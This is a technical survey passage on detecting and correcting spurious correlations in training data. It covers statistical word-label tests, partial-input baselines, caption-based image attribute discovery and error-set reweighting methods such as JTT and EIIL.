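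Common words can pass with a much weaker link to a label. At that threshold, a word that occurs 100 times must appear with the same label at least 57% of the time, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%, compared with 33% by chance. Larger datasets therefore show more of these links. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer in a random 24% of SNLI than in the full dataset.

Collecting more data in the same way doesn't make the links go away. Gardner and colleagues model a biased worker as someone who draws examples from an unbiased source with two labels, but rejects a fraction $r$ of those in which a certain word appears with the "wrong" one. Among the examples that contain the word, the share with the favoured label is then

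$$p(y\mid w)=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

If the worker rejects a fifth of such examples, the share is 56%, however many examples the worker produces.

The Bonferroni correction guards against even one false discovery, at the cost of missing weaker links that are real. *False-discovery control* instead limits the expected proportion of false discoveries among the features it flags. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, starts from each feature's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least as strong. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

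$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

and keeps the first $k$ features. With 10,000 tests and $\alpha=0.05$, Bonferroni demands a p-value below 0.000005 from every feature. If 1,000 features pass under false-discovery control, the weakest of them needs only 0.005, and on average no more than about 50 of the 1,000 should be false.

Ravuru and Srivastava use a language model to write their list of patterns, and they add further safeguards. They split the examples into two parts and run Fisher's exact test on the first. This test calculates the p-value directly from the 2×2 table, so it works even with small counts. They control the false-discovery rate across all pairs of patterns and labels, and require a minimum odds ratio because even a trivial link can be statistically significant in a large dataset. A pattern that passes must then pass again on the second part.

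Discarding any pattern that covers nearly all of a label's examples, on the assumption that it defines the label, could remove the spurious correlation a developer is looking for. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the water birds appear on a water background, so a 90% limit would exclude that background from the list of suspected correlations.

A link that replicates on held-out data is not a coincidence, but it may not hold where the developers intend to use the model, because the same workers with the same habits wrote both the training and the held-out examples.

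### Hiding part of the input

A word list contains only the features that someone thought to include. A *partial-input baseline* avoids this by training a classifier on an input from which something essential is missing. In natural language inference, the classifier sees the hypothesis but never the premise, so it should be unable to do the task. Two groups published this test in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues used a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, and Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network:

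| Test data | Always guessing the most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Poliak and colleagues tested a network that ignored the premise. On six of ten datasets, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. On one of those six, which a program had generated from linguistic annotations, it scored 86.6%, while the best published result for models that saw both sentences was 80.6%.

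The baseline shows that the hypotheses predict the label, but not which of their features do. To find these features, Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by their PMI with each label and measured sentence length. Negations were associated with contradiction, and so was "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral, probably because workers added a reason or purpose to make a sentence that might or might not be true. The instructions may have prompted some of these habits, since their sample answers for a picture of two dogs in a field included "There are animals outdoors".

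The baseline also splits the test set into pairs it got right ("easy") and pairs it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three full models scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Deleting the easy pairs from the training data would not solve the problem. If a developer removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would appear only in entailments and neutral pairs and become a cue for those labels instead.

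Later work supports the idea that the links come from how people write the examples. Lay workers and experts both wrote hypotheses for the Indonesian dataset *IndoNLI* (2021). The three words with the highest PMI in the lay data were all negations, compared with one of the top three in the expert data. Replacing the workers with language models doesn't help much. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could also predict the labels of model-written pairs from the hypothesis alone. Classifiers trained on one model's pairs did much better on other models' pairs than on SNLI, so the models' writing may share some patterns of its own. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI again relied on "not", "nobody", "no" and "never"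 to predict contradiction.

Poliak and colleagues note that a model with a high score on partial input may be using knowledge about the world, since some hypotheses are implausible whatever the premise. A dataset can also contain spurious cues even when the score is low, because a model that sees only one sentence can't detect a cue that involves both. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, examined a dataset of arguments that its makers had deliberately balanced. Four models scored exactly 50% when they saw only part of the input. The only remaining cue was whether the two texts shared a word, and it was weak.

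### Patterns longer than a word

Huang and Zhu added negation of any kind, verb tense, sentiment, names, spelling mistakes and word overlap to the list of features. They scored each feature by how unevenly the labels are distributed among the examples that have it, and lowered the score if the training and test sets were skewed in different ways. In most of the ten datasets, the five highest-scoring features were still single words. For MNLI they were "never", "no", "nothing", "any" and "anything".

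Someone still has to think of the features on such a list. Friedman, Wettig and Chen derived longer patterns from the data itself in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022). They used a probabilistic grammar, which is a set of rules for assembling sentences from smaller parts, each with a probability. They chose the rule probabilities that made the training sentences most likely, without using the labels. For sentence pairs they used a *synchronous* grammar, which builds both sentences at once from aligned words. For example, the piece "man/woman" means that "man" in the premise corresponds to "woman" in the hypothesis, and "–/tall" means the hypothesis adds "tall".

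The grammar then assigns each pair its most probable tree. Every branch that ends in actual words is a candidate feature, and Friedman and colleagues ranked these by their mutual information with the label. They grouped the top branches by the grammar symbol at their root, which produces categories that a person can recognise. To see whether the patterns mattered, they trained BERT on the same SNLI examples and compared its accuracy on validation pairs where the pattern points to the right label and where it points to the wrong one:

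| Pattern | Example | Training pairs | Most common label | BERT, pattern right | BERT, pattern wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite subject | man/woman | 1,235 | Contradiction (91.1%) | 96.9% | 61.5% |
| Opposite verb | standing/sitting | 695 | Contradiction (92.6%) | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| Added adjective | –/tall | 1,945 | Neutral (72.1%) | 94.4% | 69.2% |
| Copied verb | walking/walking | 1,326 | Entailment (68.4%) | 98.6% | 83.6% |

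When the pattern is nearly always right, the scores in the last column are based on few examples, so Friedman and colleagues also wrote new test pairs. They took sentences about, say, black dogs and added a white ball to the hypothesis, which should make the pair neutral. BERT wrongly predicted a contradiction for 71% of the originals altered this way.

The alignment between the sentences adds information. A simpler feature that is true whenever "man" occurs in the premise and "human" in the hypothesis would also cover the premise "A man is feeding ducks" paired with the hypothesis "A man is feeding a human". These simpler features matched more pairs, but they predicted the label less well and were less closely related to BERT's errors.

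The computation needed for parsing grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so doubling the length of both sentences multiplies it by 64. Because of this, Friedman and colleagues had to leave out the longest fifth of SNLI. The synchronous grammar also assumes that one tree fits both sentences, which is reasonable for short captions but less so for sentences that differ in structure.

### Two tasks with the same data

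Even a perfect list of correlations leaves open which ones are spurious. Friedman and colleagues leave that decision to the developer, and the main objection to data inspection is that the data cannot settle it. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with handwritten digits. Each digit is a 0 or a 1 and is either red or green, and the label is also 0 or 1. Scaled up to 10,000 images, with red standing for 0 and green for 1, the counts are:

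| | Colour matches label | Colour does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches label | 6,375 | 1,125 |
| Shape does not match | 2,125 | 375 |

Suppose first that the label is meant to record the digit's shape, and that the people labelling the images got 25% of them wrong. Colour happens to match the label in 80% of the first half of the images and 90% of the second half.

Now suppose the label is meant to record the colour but is wrong in 15% of cases. Shape now happens to go with the label, in 80% of one half and 70% of the other. The table is identical, and so is the frequency of every combination of shape, colour and label. So PMI, odds ratios, z-statistics and partial-input baselines give the same results for both tasks, even though the core feature of one is the spurious feature of the other.

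Lin and colleagues trained models on both versions and tested them on images where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time:

| Training method | Accuracy when shape is core | Accuracy when colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which infers batches from a first model | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which receives the true batches | 66.4% | 84.7% |
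| Training on the core feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Standard training relied on colour in both tasks. EIIL uses a preliminary training run to sort the examples into batches, then looks for features whose link to the label is the same in each batch. It relied on shape in both tasks. Only invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which was given the half each image came from, did well on both. Comparing the halves is enough to tell the tasks apart, because in the first task shape matches the label 75% of the time in both halves while colour's match rate varies, and in the second task colour has the stable match rate.

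Lin and colleagues define *invariant features* as the direct causes of the label. They proved that whenever data mixed from several sources contain a spurious feature linked to the label, another process with different invariant features could have produced exactly the same distribution. A method that uses only inputs and labels must therefore make an assumption, which will be wrong on some tasks.

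### Whether every word–label link is spurious

One could still avoid the choice by treating every link of a certain kind as spurious, as Gardner and colleagues propose for language. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which no feature on its own carries information about the label, so that $p(y\mid x_i)$ is the same for every label $y$. They argue that understanding language is such a task. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader does not judge by the word alone, because it can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence. On this view, every word with a significant $z$ is an artefact.

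Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that almost no real text could meet this standard. For example, suppose every review says that the food "was great", "wasn't great", "was disappointing" or "wasn't disappointing". If 90% of both positive and negative reviews contain no negation, "great" appears in a positive review 90% of the time. To make both the adjective and the negation uninformative, reviewers would have to write "wasn't disappointing" exactly as often as "was great", and few people would call them biased for not doing so.

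Eisenstein's alternative is to test for *counterfactual invariance*, meaning that the correct label stays the same when the feature changes. If reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment, so the correlation is worth removing. Replacing "great" with "disappointing" reverses the sentiment, so the label depends on the adjective, even in data balanced so that the two are uncorrelated.

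Counterfactual invariance doesn't resolve whether negation is a spurious feature. Adding "not" to a hypothesis often changes the correct label, so the word isn't spurious by this test, though researchers have treated it as the standard example for years. Eisenstein acknowledges that neither his criterion nor Gardner's distinguishes negations from adjectives. A model needs the word "not" to get the answer right, but makes mistakes if it relies on the word alone. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this are more common in language tasks than features that are irrelevant to the label.

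Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept Gardner's reasoning and show that it also applies to combinations of words. For example, a training set might label "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set passes Gardner's test. But a model can still memorise the pairs, and would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". A developer would therefore have to balance pairs of words, then triples, and so on. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, nothing in the data predicts the label, so a model can't learn the task from it.

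Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that all such links should be removed. When a text leaves something out, people rely on defaults, such as assuming that someone who receives a gift is happy, and a model without these defaults would understand less. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which developers may want to suppress even where the correlation is real. For other cases, they recommend training on more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and letting models decline to answer when the text is ambiguous.

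Part of this disagreement is about what the model is for. Gardner and colleagues agree that the link between "amazing" and praise is useful for sorting film reviews, but object to it as evidence that a machine understands language. The link is therefore spurious only for the second purpose. They also make exceptions to their rule. In a study of whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it, they found that "of" after "have" nearly always belongs to the noun, but they did not count this as an artefact because English grammar almost requires it.

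### Knowledge from outside the data

Each of these methods thus relies on something that the counts do not contain:

| Method | Outside knowledge that separates spurious from core |
|---|---|
| Word–label tests | How people produced the examples, and whether the link exists in other text |
| Partial-input baselines | That the task cannot be done properly without the missing part |
| Ravuru and Srivastava's patterns | A language model's judgement of what the task logically requires |
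| Grammar induction | The judgement of a person who reads the patterns |
| Competency problems | A theory of language in which no word settles the label alone |
| Counterfactual invariance | Which changes to a text leave the correct label the same |
| ZIN | A recorded variable, such as time or place, that meets two conditions |

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words are associated with contradiction in sentences that crowd workers wrote for the task, but not in text that people produced under more natural conditions. A developer who knows this can call the link spurious without first deciding whether "not" is part of the meaning.

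The recorded variable in ZIN takes the place of known batches. The method divides the examples by this variable $Z$ in whatever way most disturbs the links between features and label, and trains a model to use only the links that survive. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, this finds the invariant features if two conditions hold, and that it fails if either one does not. First, once the invariant features $X_v$ are known, no division $\rho(Z)$ of the data may reveal anything more about the label:

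$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)$$

Second, for every spurious feature $X_s$ there must be some division that changes its link to the label:

$$H(Y\mid X_s)-H(Y\mid X_s,\rho(Z))>0$$

A developer can't avoid needing $Z$ by calculating the division from the inputs and labels alone. For example, sorting the examples into batches by label violates the first condition, because an example's batch then reveals its label.

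The choice of $Z$ makes a large difference. Lin and colleagues trained models to detect smiles in CelebA, with gender as the spurious feature, and used other columns such as youth and eyeglasses as $Z$. With one column, accuracy on the worst group was 47.6%, the same as for standard training. With seven columns it was 67.3%, and IRM, which was given the gender labels, reached 75.0%.

In another test, Lin and colleagues trained models to recognise types of land cover in satellite data from outside Africa and tested them on data from Africa. Standard training scored 58.3%, and ZIN scored 66.1% with location as $Z$ but 62.5% with climate. They attribute the lower score with climate to the fact that climate helps to predict land cover, which breaks the first condition. EIIL, which used neither variable, scored 64.8%, so its assumption suited this task, though it had failed on the digits whose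 colour was core.

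## Naming image attributes that nobody has annotated

Image files store only the colours of pixels, so someone has to describe the pictures in words before a statistic can compare their contents with their labels. Researchers who automate this mostly follow the same steps. A *vision-language model*, which handles both images and text, writes a caption or a list of tags for each image. A program merges synonyms, such as "TV" and "television", and uses a statistic to find the words linked to a class. The researchers then check the result, for example by correcting the data and testing whether a newly trained model does better on bias-conflicting images.

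### Scoring the tags

*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses LLaVA, an open vision-language model, to tag every training image. A photo of a male doctor might get the tags "male", "tie" and "glasses". Its detector, StaB (Statistical Bias Detector), discards tags that match the class label and checks the rest against two conditions.

Condition 1 is that the attribute $a$ makes the class $c$ more likely, so $P(c\mid a)>P(c)$. This is the same as a pointwise mutual information above zero, and rare tags meet it easily. Suppose half of 10,000 faces are young and only one has the tag "snow". If that face is young, then 100% of the faces tagged "snow" are young, compared with 50% of all faces.

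Condition 2 is about entropy. Among the tags that pass condition 1, StaB picks the one that removes the most uncertainty about the class:

$$a^{c}_{\text{bias}}=\arg\max_{a:\,P(c\mid a)>P(c)} MI(Z_c;W_a)$$

Here $Z_c$ records whether an image belongs to class $c$, and $W_a$ whether its tags include $a$. The "snow" tag determines the class of one face in 10,000, so it provides about 0.0001 bits of information about class. A tag on 95% of the young faces and 5% of the old ones would provide 0.71 bits.

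Seo and colleagues tried each condition alone on BFFHQ, a collection of faces in which the young people are women and the old people are men. Condition 1 alone picked "snacks" for the young and "brazil" for the old. Mutual information alone picked "man" for both classes, because with only two classes, anything that identifies one also identifies the other. With both conditions, StaB picked "woman" for the young and "man" for the old. On Waterbirds it picked "water" for water birds and "forest" for land birds.

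A drawback of the entropy condition is that mutual information scores rare features too low even when they are highly predictive, as with the negation words in MNLI. StaB keeps only the top attribute for each class unless the developer asks for more, so it can miss them.

StaB also can't distinguish spurious features from core ones. On handwritten digits with a different colour for each class, it ranked "red" first for 0 and "orange" first for 1. When 1% or 5% of the examples were bias-conflicting, it ranked "circle" third for 0 and "thin" third for 1. Both describe the digit's shape, which defines the label, so a developer who removed the top three attributes would also remove a core feature.

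### Editing the images

Once StaB has named an attribute, BiasEdit makes two new versions of each training image with Step1X-Edit, a model that edits pictures from written instructions. One version changes only the spurious feature, and the other changes only the class. If the class is age and the spurious feature is gender, a young woman becomes a young man in the first version and an old woman in the second. Seo and colleagues added both versions to the original data and trained a classifier in the standard way.

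They concentrated on the hardest case, training sets with no bias-conflicting examples at all:

| Training set | Bias-conflicting test images: standard training | Bias-conflicting test images: BiasEdit | Other test images: standard training | Other test images: BiasEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.6% | 91.3% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| BFFHQ (age, with gender spurious) | 38.0% | 62.5% | 99.3% | 98.9% |
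| Dogs and cats (with fur brightness spurious) | 20.0% | 59.0% | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| Waterbirds | 21.7% | 58.3% | 95.1% | 91.5% |

When every young face in the data is a woman's, no statistic can show whether the label stands for age or gender. BiasEdit relies on the class name to tell them apart. StaB discards tags that mean "young", and the editing model has already learned from other data what a young man looks like. BiasEdit would therefore struggle with a class whose name doesn't describe it, such as "type B".

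The networks were small and mostly started from random weights, so these scores can't be compared with those of the pretrained ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues used. Some other methods did better on bias-conflicting images but much worse on the rest. One such method, which gives extra weight to examples that are likely to be bias-conflicting, scored 63.1% on the bias-conflicting images in Waterbirds and 48.4% on the others.

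Editing the images contributed more to the improvement than adding images did. When Seo and colleagues cut the enlarged Waterbirds set back to its original size, the average of the two test scores fell only from 74.9% to 74.1%, compared with 58.4% for standard training. When they had a model generate new pictures from altered captions instead of editing existing ones, the average was 62.0%. On BFFHQ, the classifier trained with generated pictures did worse than the one with standard training, probably because captions leave out details such as pose and camera angle.

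The gain was smaller on photos of doctors and nurses from the web. StaB identified "male" as the attribute correlated with doctors and "female" as the one correlated with nurses. Editing raised accuracy on bias-conflicting images from 44.0% to 53.1%, but lowered it on the other images from 92.4% to 88.3%.

### Counting combinations of concepts

StaB scores one tag at a time. *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConBias, which also scores combinations. ConBias relies on the developer to supply a list of the concepts in each image, taken from existing annotations or, for Waterbirds, from captions that other researchers had extracted.

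ConBias turns these lists into a graph. Every class and concept is a node, and an edge between two nodes records how many images contain both. A *clique* is a set of concepts that are all connected to each other and to a class, such as beach and ocean with "water bird". For each set of concepts that forms a clique with every class, ConBias compares the number of images per class. If 300 water birds and 20 land birds appeared with both beach and ocean, it would add 280 new pictures of land birds with a beach and an ocean. An image generator makes the backgrounds, and the program pastes in birds cut from the original photos.

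On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on bias-conflicting images from 44.9% to 69.3%. However, random distortions of the training images, which require no inspection of the data, raised it to 60.2%. On UrbanCars, correcting for combinations of the two spurious features helped only slightly, giving 53.2% accuracy on bias-conflicting images, compared with 51.3% when correcting for each feature separately.

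The counting rule could mislead a developer in two ways. First, it compares raw counts, and Waterbirds has 3,682 land birds but only 1,113 water birds. A concept found in 10% of each would appear with 368 land birds and 111 water birds, so ConBias would call for 257 more water birds with that concept, even though it is unrelated to the label. The rule also skips any concept that occurs with only one class. The coloured patches in ISIC appear only on benign lesions, so ConBias would ignore them even if someone had put them on the list.

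The number of cliques can grow exponentially with the number of concepts, so Chakraborty and colleagues limit cliques to four members.

### Working back from a model's errors

StaB and ConBias don't need a trained classifier. Bias-to-Text does, because it starts from the classifier's mistakes. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, took the labelled validation images that a classifier got wrong, captioned them, and extracted up to 20 keywords for each class. They then used CLIP to measure how similar each keyword $a$ is to the misclassified images of that class and to the correctly classified ones:

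$$s(a)=\text{sim}(a,D_{\text{wrong}})-\text{sim}(a,D_{\text{correct}})$$

For water birds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "forest" 2.27, while "bird" scored close to zero because it fits both sets equally well. The high-scoring keywords describe the exceptions to the spurious correlation. For blond people in CelebA, the keyword was "man" because the classifier had learned to associate blond hair with women.

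Kim and colleagues used the keywords to sort the training images into groups and then applied group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.7%, about the same as the 89.9% that group DRO reached with the true groups. They chose the training settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so the method still needed some group annotations.

The method starts from errors, so it can find correlations that nobody planted. In ImageNet, CLIP often mistook ants for bees, and the keyword for these errors was "flower". On photos of household objects from around the world, an ImageNet classifier failed on wardrobes in poor homes. The keyword was "cave", because these wardrobes often stood in dark rooms.

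A model's errors can reveal a spurious correlation only if the images include some exceptions to it. Seo and colleagues ran Bias-to-Text on BFFHQ with different proportions of these exceptions, called bias-conflicting examples. When 5% of the images were bias-conflicting, the top keywords were "man" for the young and "woman" for the old, which correctly pointed to gender. When none were, the top keywords were "glasses" and "jugglings". StaB's choices were the same in both cases.

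### Asking a language model what to look for

A language model can also suggest attributes from a class name alone. Developers have used such lists to help vision-language models recognise objects. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) found in *Black Sheep in the Herd* that the lists can also include the object's surroundings, although developers have usually assumed that they describe the object itself. When asked what a mountain bike looks like, a language model listed trees and a road as well as wheels and a handle.

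In a manual check of the lists, 5% to 7% of the attributes were spurious. For classes absent from training, removing these attributes raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 67.7% with one recognition method and from 66.1% to 67.7% with another. Telling the language model to focus on the object itself reduced the spurious share only slightly, from 6.1% to 5.8%.

Tian and colleagues' own method does use the training images. GPT-4V, a vision-language model, lists the contents of a photo, identifies which items are part of the object, and describes the object in detail. Tian and colleagues train a linear classifier on CLIP's scores for all these attributes. They call an attribute spurious if it is not part of the object but has at least as much weight as the object's lowest-weighted attribute. This adapts the threshold to each class, but if even one of the object's attributes is useless to the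 classifier, almost everything in the background could count as spurious.

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) starts from the class name alone. The researchers have GPT-4 propose 32 objects or background elements for each class, then filter out those that are part of the target object or hard to locate in a picture. An object detector ranks the images by how clearly they show each remaining cue, much as earlier "spuriosity rankings" did with human help. The researchers then ask the model under test whether the target object is present, and compare its answers on the images at the two ends of the ranking.

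Averaged over the classes of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects that were in the picture 88.0% of the time when the strongest cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. SpurLens reports the cue with the largest gap for each class, which tends to exaggerate the effect, since the largest of many noisy measurements is usually partly luck. The detector seems reliable, because the gaps were almost the same (a correlation of 0.988) when people marked the cues by hand in a sample of 20 cases.

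SpurLens needs a model to test, but that model doesn't have to be trained on the images. The results therefore show which cues that model relies on, and those cues may not be correlated with the label in a developer's own training set.

### Auditing a model that ranks images

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also audits an existing model, one that ranks images by how well they match a search query. It captions every image, uses a language model to extract objects and descriptions from the captions, and merges synonyms. It then compares how often each item occurs among the top-ranked images and in the whole collection. It needs no labels or trained classifier apart from the ranking model.

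In a search of a collection of faces for "good", one model favoured people who were smiling. In a test with a planted bias, half of a set of television pictures was turned grey, and a search for "expensive" returned no grey pictures in the top 20 results. If the model had ignored colour, the chance of this would have been about one in a million.

Of 15 associations from one face collection that were tested on another, 14 had the same direction in both. This is good evidence that the associations come from the ranking models and not from a single set of pictures.

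The Waterbirds check is much weaker because it uses the test set, which is balanced and so contains no correlation between birds and backgrounds. Parent and colleagues report that "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" were frequent in the test set's captions, and conclude that SPELUNKA recovers the known correlation. The word counts also do not show which birds were in the pictures or how a model ranked them. They show only that the captions mention backgrounds, which is a precondition for finding the correlation in the training set.

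The methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Source of the names | Link to the class or query | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| StaB | Tags for all training images | Counts and mutual information | Not needed |
| ConBias | Existing annotations or captions | Difference in counts between classes | Not needed |
| Bias-to-Text | Captions of misclassified images | Similarity to errors | Needed |
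| Tian and colleagues | GPT-4V's answers about training images | Weight in a linear model | Needed, but only a linear layer on CLIP |
| SpurLens | GPT-4, from the class name | Change in a model's answers | Not needed, but requires a model to test |
| SPELUNKA | Captions of all images | Frequency among top results | Not needed, but requires a ranking model |

### What the captions leave out

An attribute that the captions never mention gets no score. Kim and colleagues compared five captioning models on Waterbirds and CelebA. Captions from all five yielded "man", "forest", "bamboo" and "beach", but two models missed "ocean" and only one found "lake". The researchers suggest combining several captioning models.

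Even occasional omissions make a tag less informative. If a tagger mentioned water in only half of the Waterbirds training pictures that show it, the tag "water" would carry just 0.19 bits of information, compared with 0.54 for the background itself. Splitting one attribute among several words has a similar effect. StaB's top three tags for water birds were "water", "ocean" and "sea", each of which captured only part of the background.

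Some visual cues have no ordinary name. The attributes that stood out in the G-AUDIT study were the year and original size of skin images. A caption is unlikely to mention either of these, or the position of a metal token in an X-ray. SpurLens drops cues such as "sunlight" because its detector can't draw a box around them. For the dogs and cats, StaB returned "black" and "brown", although the planted feature was how light or dark the fur was.

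Captioners do badly on unfamiliar kinds of images. Kim and colleagues tried their captioner on chest X-rays and got descriptions such as "broken nose". Satellite images produced captions like "city from the air", which are accurate but useless for telling the images apart. Developers of medical models would need either a captioner trained on medical images or recorded metadata, which G-AUDIT uses.

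### When the captioner has the same bias

Parent and colleagues offer a proof that a biased captioner still gets the direction of an association right. Suppose it mentions an item in a share $\alpha$ of the images that contain it, and wrongly mentions it in a share $\beta$ of those that don't. Then the expected difference in frequency between the top results and the full collection is

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

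which has the right sign whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. But this assumes that the captioner makes errors at the same rate in both sets of images. Suppose 10% of the pictures in each set contain a boat, and the captioner finds 90% of the boats. If it wrongly reports a boat in 2% of the other pictures overall, but in 10% of those among the top results because they mostly show water, boats will seem to appear in 10.8% of the collection and 18% of the top results. The true difference is zero.

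Vision-language models can themselves be misled by spurious cues. Hosseini and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.6 reported absent objects in 21.8% of COCO images that contained the strongest misleading cue, and in 2.7% of those without it. They also gave models a definition of a water bird and tested them on Waterbirds without training them on it. LLaVA recognised 59.3% of the water birds over water but only 13.2% over land. Hosseini and colleagues caution that the artificial images in Waterbirds may confuse models for other reasons.

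Bias-to-Text may have the same problem. One of its highest-scoring keywords for misclassified land birds was "seagull". Gulls count as water birds, so the captioner may have named the species based on the sea behind the bird. A developer could then mistake a captioning error for a property of the data.

Using a different language model to propose attributes offers only limited protection against missing some. When Hosseini and colleagues compared GPT-4's suggestions with those of Gemini and Qwen, between 42% and 52% of the other models' suggestions were nearly identical to one of GPT-4's. They take this as a sign that the results don't depend on the choice of model, but it could also mean that the models miss the same attributes.

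### Tests with known answers

Researchers usually test these methods on correlations they already know about. When StaB returns "forest" for land birds, Seo and colleagues know this is correct because Sagawa and colleagues added the forest backgrounds. A developer with a new dataset would not know which tags to trust or what the method had missed.

Better accuracy after a repair is stronger evidence than a plausible keyword, but it doesn't measure how many spurious correlations the method missed. Hosseini and colleagues say that SpurLens aims to find some strong cues reliably, not all of them. These methods can find new correlations, such as the flowers behind the ants, but nobody has a complete list of the spurious correlations in ImageNet to compare their findings with.

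Planting a bias, as Parent and colleagues did with the grey televisions, at least gives the test a definite answer. The test would be more convincing if one team planted several biases, including some without ordinary names, and another team searched for them without knowing what they were or how many had been planted.

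## Finding affected examples with a preliminary training run

A model can learn a spurious cue that no caption or metadata records, such as the position of a metal token in an X-ray. It then tends to learn the examples that fit the cue sooner than those that contradict it. Developers can therefore train a throwaway model and treat the training examples it handles poorly as probably bias-conflicting, without having to identify the cue.

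### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* (JTT) does this in four steps:

1. Train a model the standard way, but only for $T$ epochs (passes through the data).
2. Collect the error set $E$, which contains every training example that the model still gets wrong.
3. Copy the examples in $E$ so that each appears $\lambda$ times per epoch and every other example appears once.
4. Train a new model on the enlarged set.

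The second model therefore minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$$

The best settings on Waterbirds were $T=60$ and $\lambda=100$, and on CelebA $T=1$ and $\lambda=50$. Worst-group accuracy rose on all four test sets. Group DRO, which receives the group of every training example, gives a rough upper limit:

| Test set | Standard training | JTT | Group DRO |
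|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

Average accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 7.6 points.

The error set can include many examples that fit the spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, just over half of its roughly 260 images were water birds over water, probably because water birds are rare and the first model tends to get them wrong on any background. About a quarter were land birds over water. The set contained 87.5% of the water birds on land, but these made up less than a fifth of its images.

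These images still helped: worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% without them. It was 75.9% when the researchers used the true groups to upweight only the bias-conflicting images. Some of JTT's benefit therefore comes from correcting an imbalance between the labels, which a developer could see by counting the examples with each label. On CivilComments, balancing the labels did about as well as group DRO.

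### Learning from Failure and EIIL

Two related methods also start from a biased model. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained two networks side by side, one deliberately biased and the other meant to avoid the bias. The biased network's loss multiplies each example's usual gradient by $p^q$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. With $q=0.7$, an example keeps 93% of its gradient when $p$ is 0.9, but only 20% when $p$ is 0.1. This makes the network concentrate on the examples it found easy at the start.

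The other network weights each example by

$$W(x)=\frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x)+\ell_D(x)}$$

where $\ell_B$ is the biased network's loss on the example and $\ell_D$ is its own. Examples that only the biased network finds hard get a weight close to 1.

Nam and colleagues based this on experiments with coloured digits, in which 99% of the training images had the colour typical of their digit. A network trained to recognise the digit scored 50.3% on images with unrelated colours, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to recognise the colour scored almost 100% either way. The same correlation did harm only when the spurious feature was easier to learn than the core one. When the network was learning to recognise the digit, its loss on bias-conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only when its loss on the other images was near zero.

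When 99.5% of the training digits had the matching colour, Learning from Failure raised accuracy on balanced test images from 35.3% to 63.4%, compared with 59.7% for group DRO. But *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method's worst-group accuracy was 0% on a five-class version of the digits.

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) starts from a single reference model, usually one trained the standard way. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, look for features $\Phi(x)$ that predict the label equally well in two environments (batches of data) $e_1$ and $e_2$:

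$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x),e_1]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x),e_2]$$

Nobody has recorded the environments, so EIIL divides the training examples in whatever way makes the reference model violate this equation most. If the model looks only at the background, EIIL puts images whose background matches the bird in the first environment and the rest in the second. A water background then always means a water bird in the first environment and never in the second. EIIL then trains a new model to do well in both, using IRM or group DRO. On Waterbirds, this improved worst-group accuracy by 18% over standard training.

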